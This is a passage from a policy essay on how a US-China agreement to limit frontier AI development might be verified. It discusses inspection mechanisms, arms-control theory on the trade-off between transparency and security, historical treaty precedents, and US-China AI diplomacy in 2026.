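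Violations are also harder to define for research than for training runs. Inspectors can check a training run against a numerical limit, but they would have to judge whether research was likely to make frontier AI more capable. The same experiment might be meant to make a model safer, cheaper or more powerful. Chip sensors would help little, because permitted and forbidden experiments can use chips in the same way.

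Inspectors would have some advantages. A secret team would eventually need more chips to test which of its ideas also work in large models. Few people can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that banning the research would reduce effort on it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
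|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, searches at short notice |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automatic review of code, signed statements by employees |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what models are used for |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Stronger security for algorithms and data |

Five of the 28 methods are not verification in the usual sense: public statements by leaders, education for researchers, and the three measures against spreading knowledge and models. Governments could most easily start using whistleblower schemes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements, though Scher thinks signed statements would do little against a highly competent adversary. Searches have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand an inspection of any site in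 another member state at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

For declared companies, Scher favours automatic code review, in which an AI system would check a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had found a way to fool the system.

Inspectors could also review large training runs for methods that nobody had used before the ban. A secret team might find a better algorithm on eight chips, but using it on a monitored cluster would risk exposing the team. An unexplained jump in model test scores would also be a reason to investigate, because new models should not be getting much better if training and research had both stopped.

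Checks on research are more intrusive than checks on chips. They could involve monitoring software on researchers' computers, supervised workplaces and official review of papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A covert research project now needs both chips and rare human experts, who might reveal it. If AI systems become able to do the research themselves, the project will need only the chips.

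## Why governments accept or refuse inspection

Inspections inside data centres and laboratories would need the consent of both Beijing and Washington. Governments have rarely agreed to such intrusive inspections, even when limiting their weapons would have saved both sides a lot of money. One explanation is that inspectors also see things they did not come to check.

### The trade-off between openness and security

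Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out the argument in three steps:

1. A state will keep an agreement only if it would probably be caught cheating. The agreement therefore needs a minimum level of openness.
2. The same openness exposes weaknesses that have nothing to do with the agreement. If inspectors learned enough, their government might do better by exploiting those weaknesses than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state therefore sets a maximum level of openness.
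3. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they make no agreement.

Sometimes spies and satellites provide the minimum on their own, and the two sides can agree on limits without any inspections.

The first step can be written as a formula. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, a state has no reason to cheat if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

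Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, G is the gain from successful cheating and k is the cost of trying. The table uses invented figures, with λ at 10% and k at 1.

| Situation | S | G | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate prize for cheating | 10 | 60 | 44% |
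| Larger prize | 10 | 100 | 89% |
| Moderate prize, less valuable agreement | 6 | 60 | 81% |

If inspections could have at most a 60% chance of detecting a violation without revealing too much, only the first agreement would be possible. An AI agreement may be closer to the other two. A secret lead in AI could be worth a lot, and agreeing to hold back would save less money than a limit on missiles, because companies can sell the models they pay to develop.

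Iraq's history gives the theory some support. The country had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Foreign governments could misread a Chinese refusal to admit inspectors in the same way.

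The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in 1987 shows that better-designed inspections can ease the problem. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. The two sides later settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

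Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the main obstacle is China's and Russia's aims, which rule out meaningful agreements because neither country wants stability as the United States defines it. Coe and Vaynman would reply that hostile aims matter little if monitoring is good enough to expose cheating at once. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the more modest claim that both sides have to be open to a deal before its enforcement is worth discussing. That claim fits the events of 2026 better than the trade-off does, because Beijing dismissed the calls for pacing without discussing the terms of inspection.

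### Missiles, microbes and data centres

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two variables:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely, which raises the minimum level of openness.
- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors see more unrelated secrets, which lowers the maximum.

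Vaynman and Volpe applied these variables to 24 military technologies. The table shows four of their cases and adds AI data centres for comparison.

| Technology | Is military use easy to distinguish? | Is it widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | No | American and Soviet limits |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits in 1922 and 1930, without inspections |
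| Nuclear material | No | No | International inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Yes | A ban with no verification body |
| AI data centres | The building is easy to recognise, but its use is not | Yes | No agreement |

A technology's place in this table can change. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched satellites and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. The United States wanted to inspect both programmes, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. The Soviet Union later moved its missiles into underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. The United States then stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement more to better satellites than to these changes in the Soviet programmes.

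Which earlier inspection cases AI data centres resemble depends on what an agreement limits. A limit on the number of very large sites would resemble a missile treaty, since the sites are few and visible. A limit on what the chips do would have the same problem as biotechnology, because one cluster can serve shoppers and an intelligence agency on the same day. If companies did their largest training runs in separate buildings, inspecting AI would be more like inspecting nuclear material, because inspectors could visit those buildings without seeing much else.

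Vaynman and Volpe's results are only indirect evidence about AI, because their data set covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them but leaves out components and general means of production. They say most of the excluded technologies would be both hard to distinguish and widely used.

### The test-ban talks and the Biological Weapons Convention

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed some on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that year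 did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

Governments would have to make the same kind of judgement about AI. In the earlier example of a 20,000-chip cluster, inspectors could not explain nine million chip-hours, and no engineer could say whether that was acceptable. Governments could also copy the 1963 solution by limiting only what they can see from outside, such as very large sites. But this would leave out more than it did in 1963, because no instrument outside China detects training runs, whereas foreign instruments could record many underground explosions.

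The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but still has no standing body to verify compliance. Part of the reason is that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory that houses it may contain many trade secrets. Negotiations on a verification protocol broke down over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

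All three disputes would probably return in talks on AI, because AI companies want to protect their methods, armed forces and intelligence agencies use the same models for defence, and Beijing objects to American export controls. An AI agreement would be easier to verify in one respect, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, while a dangerous microbe can be grown in a small laboratory.

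Both precedents may still make AI inspection look easier than it is. Some Cold War agreements were possible partly because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. According to War on the Rocks, an AI race might instead end with one side holding a lasting monopoly, which would give the likely winner much less reason to stop. Secrets are also more valuable in AI. After a visit to a missile factory, an inspector's country would still have to build its own missiles, but it could gain months of progress if the inspector learned a new training method.

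### Declaring training runs in advance

War on the Rocks tests these ideas on a modest hypothetical agreement. The United States and China would each have to declare any training run above a certain size before it began and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop training. The purpose is to give each side warning of what the other is about to do.

National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run office would compare reports from these records with lists of chips, and could ask for access to a site if the two did not match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

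Even this agreement would reveal much more than compliance. From the records and visits, each side could learn:

- how quickly the other can assemble computing power, and where its bottlenecks are;
- which sites do national-security work;
- how a leading laboratory organises its training;
- how often the laboratory runs experiments, judging by the timing of its reports;
- how reliable the country's chips are, judging by breakdowns.

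An honest list of chips would pose a further risk for China because it would show which companies held smuggled Nvidia processors. Washington could use the list to prosecute the suppliers and tighten export controls. This could happen even if American inspectors behaved properly, since their government would only be enforcing its own laws. Beijing might therefore want an amnesty for chips already in the country before it declared anything.

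War on the Rocks proposes that any monitoring system should be "filterable". The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what it collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory did something similar. An AI equivalent might analyse a company's records on a secure cluster and report only whether an undeclared run had taken place. According to War on the Rocks, whether this could work against a determined state remains conjecture.

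A filter could probably protect a model's weights and code, but it could not hide the declaration. If Alibaba declared a run three times larger than its last one, American officials would know roughly when to expect a stronger model, which is the purpose of the agreement. Analysts could also combine a series of yes-or-no reports with power data, satellite images and job advertisements to get a good picture of a company's plans, and future AI systems might extract more from stored reports than anyone can today. Better analysis would make cheating easier to catch, but it would also expose more secrets.

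### What the leader and the follower would gain

The United States, as the leader, would get earlier notice that China was catching up. It could then slow down with less fear of being overtaken unnoticed, which is what the American supporters of pacing want. In exchange, the United States would let China know when the next American advance was coming.

China, as the follower, would get that notice and some protection against a sudden American breakthrough. But it would lose the chance to catch up in secret and would reveal how much computing power it has.

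The bargain looks reasonable if both governments expect any lead to be temporary. If American leaders believe a one-year lead could become permanent, warning China only helps it respond, and War on the Rocks concludes that the leading country would then have no incentive to take part. China would have little reason to accept a cap on training, because a cap would preserve the American lead. The declaration agreement avoids that objection by letting China keep catching up.

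### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington because diplomats ran them without institutions that had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

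Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

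The two governments' published accounts are nearly identical, judging by the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference is harmless, but it shows that the two governments describe even a simple agreement differently.

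Neither Beijing nor Washington favours a deliberate slowdown. Beijing has objected to measures that might stop China catching up. Trump told CBS News in November, "I don't mind guardrails", but said he did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position" (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). He also claimed that China had no guardrails, although it has had binding rules on public AI services since 2023.

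On 10 November, Bessent set out an agenda for the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release, keep humans in control and report serious incidents directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting despite disputes over AI chips and export controls. Trump said afterwards that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

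The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent made the most specific claim about it. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was broader. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, without mentioning the armed forces (Rediff (2026), *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*).

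### No provision for verification

None of the published statements provides for verification. The September agreement covers an exchange of views and a means of communication. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained after Shenzhen how the understanding on military AI would work. The understanding would also be exceptionally hard to check, because an inspector would need to know who approves an attack and how much time that person has to think, and armed forces keep both secret.

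The incident channel is also unfinished. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, there was no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government first needs to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

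Once the warning channel works, it could provide a small test of Beijing's honesty. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's network, American investigators might trace it, and they would notice if Beijing had sent no warning. But they could not see an accident that stayed inside a Chinese laboratory, so they could not conclude from Beijing's silence that none had happened.

### Who could carry out an agreement

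Asia Society argues that in both governments, the people who know how to test frontier models usually can't give orders, and the agencies with that authority usually lack the expertise. Neither government has publicly made any agency responsible for verifying an AI agreement, so the table lists the agencies whose current work comes closest.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI, and the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
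| Checking chips and data centres | Commerce Department | The planning commission (NDRC) and the industry ministry |
| Assessing security risks | NSA | Ministry of State Security and the armed forces |
| Negotiating | Treasury and State Departments | Foreign Ministry, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng on trade |

CAISI is the obvious American choice for testing, but it relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has more experience with secret work and has assessed Anthropic's models in a classified setting since 2024.

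China has no equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes and does not test models itself, though some of its members do. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad but cannot direct the planning commission, the security services or the armed forces. A Chinese negotiator might therefore promise access to data centres that other parts of the state would then refuse to open.

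Technical talks could also run into the trade-off between access and security. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington can easily see this as an attempt to obtain American technology. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and lead to technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty.

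Several specialists are even more cautious about formal limits. Kyle Chan called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as The Straits Times reported. When asked whether arms control was a suitable framework, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, replied, "The short answer is no" (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment preferred to begin with technical exchanges, for example on how to test models that recognise when they are being tested.

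### What might persuade Beijing or Washington

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It therefore recommends that the United States be prepared to use the "threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, and give up the threat in exchange for pacing. Such pressure, whether through trade or tighter chip controls, would make refusal more damaging and might persuade an unwilling government to negotiate. But it would not reduce what inspectors could expose. Iraq endured years of sanctions and air strikes and still kept inspectors away from the places that mattered most to Saddam's safety. China can also retaliate, since American industry depends on its rare earths. Any threat to trade would endanger a truce that both presidents have extended until 10 January 2027.

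**Access to chips.** Washington could sell advanced chips only to Chinese companies that accept monitoring, much as Belfield proposed denying them to companies that refuse oversight. Legal sales would also make China's chips easier to count. The American objection is that the chips would help China catch up, and inspectors could not undo that if Beijing later expelled them. The offer may also have little appeal in Beijing, which told its companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200. After Shenzhen, Bessent said Washington would instead restrict sales of advanced chips.

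**Mutual warning.** Under the declaration agreement, each side opens up in return for the other doing the same. This requires no concessions on trade or chips, and China does not have to accept second place. The objection comes from the United States, as the leader, because a president who believes that "whoever wins SI wins", as Trump said after Shenzhen, has little reason to tell China when the next large training run will start. The argument for mutual warning would be stronger if American officials thought their lead was too short to be decisive, or if they feared an accident in a Chinese laboratory as much as a Chinese victory.
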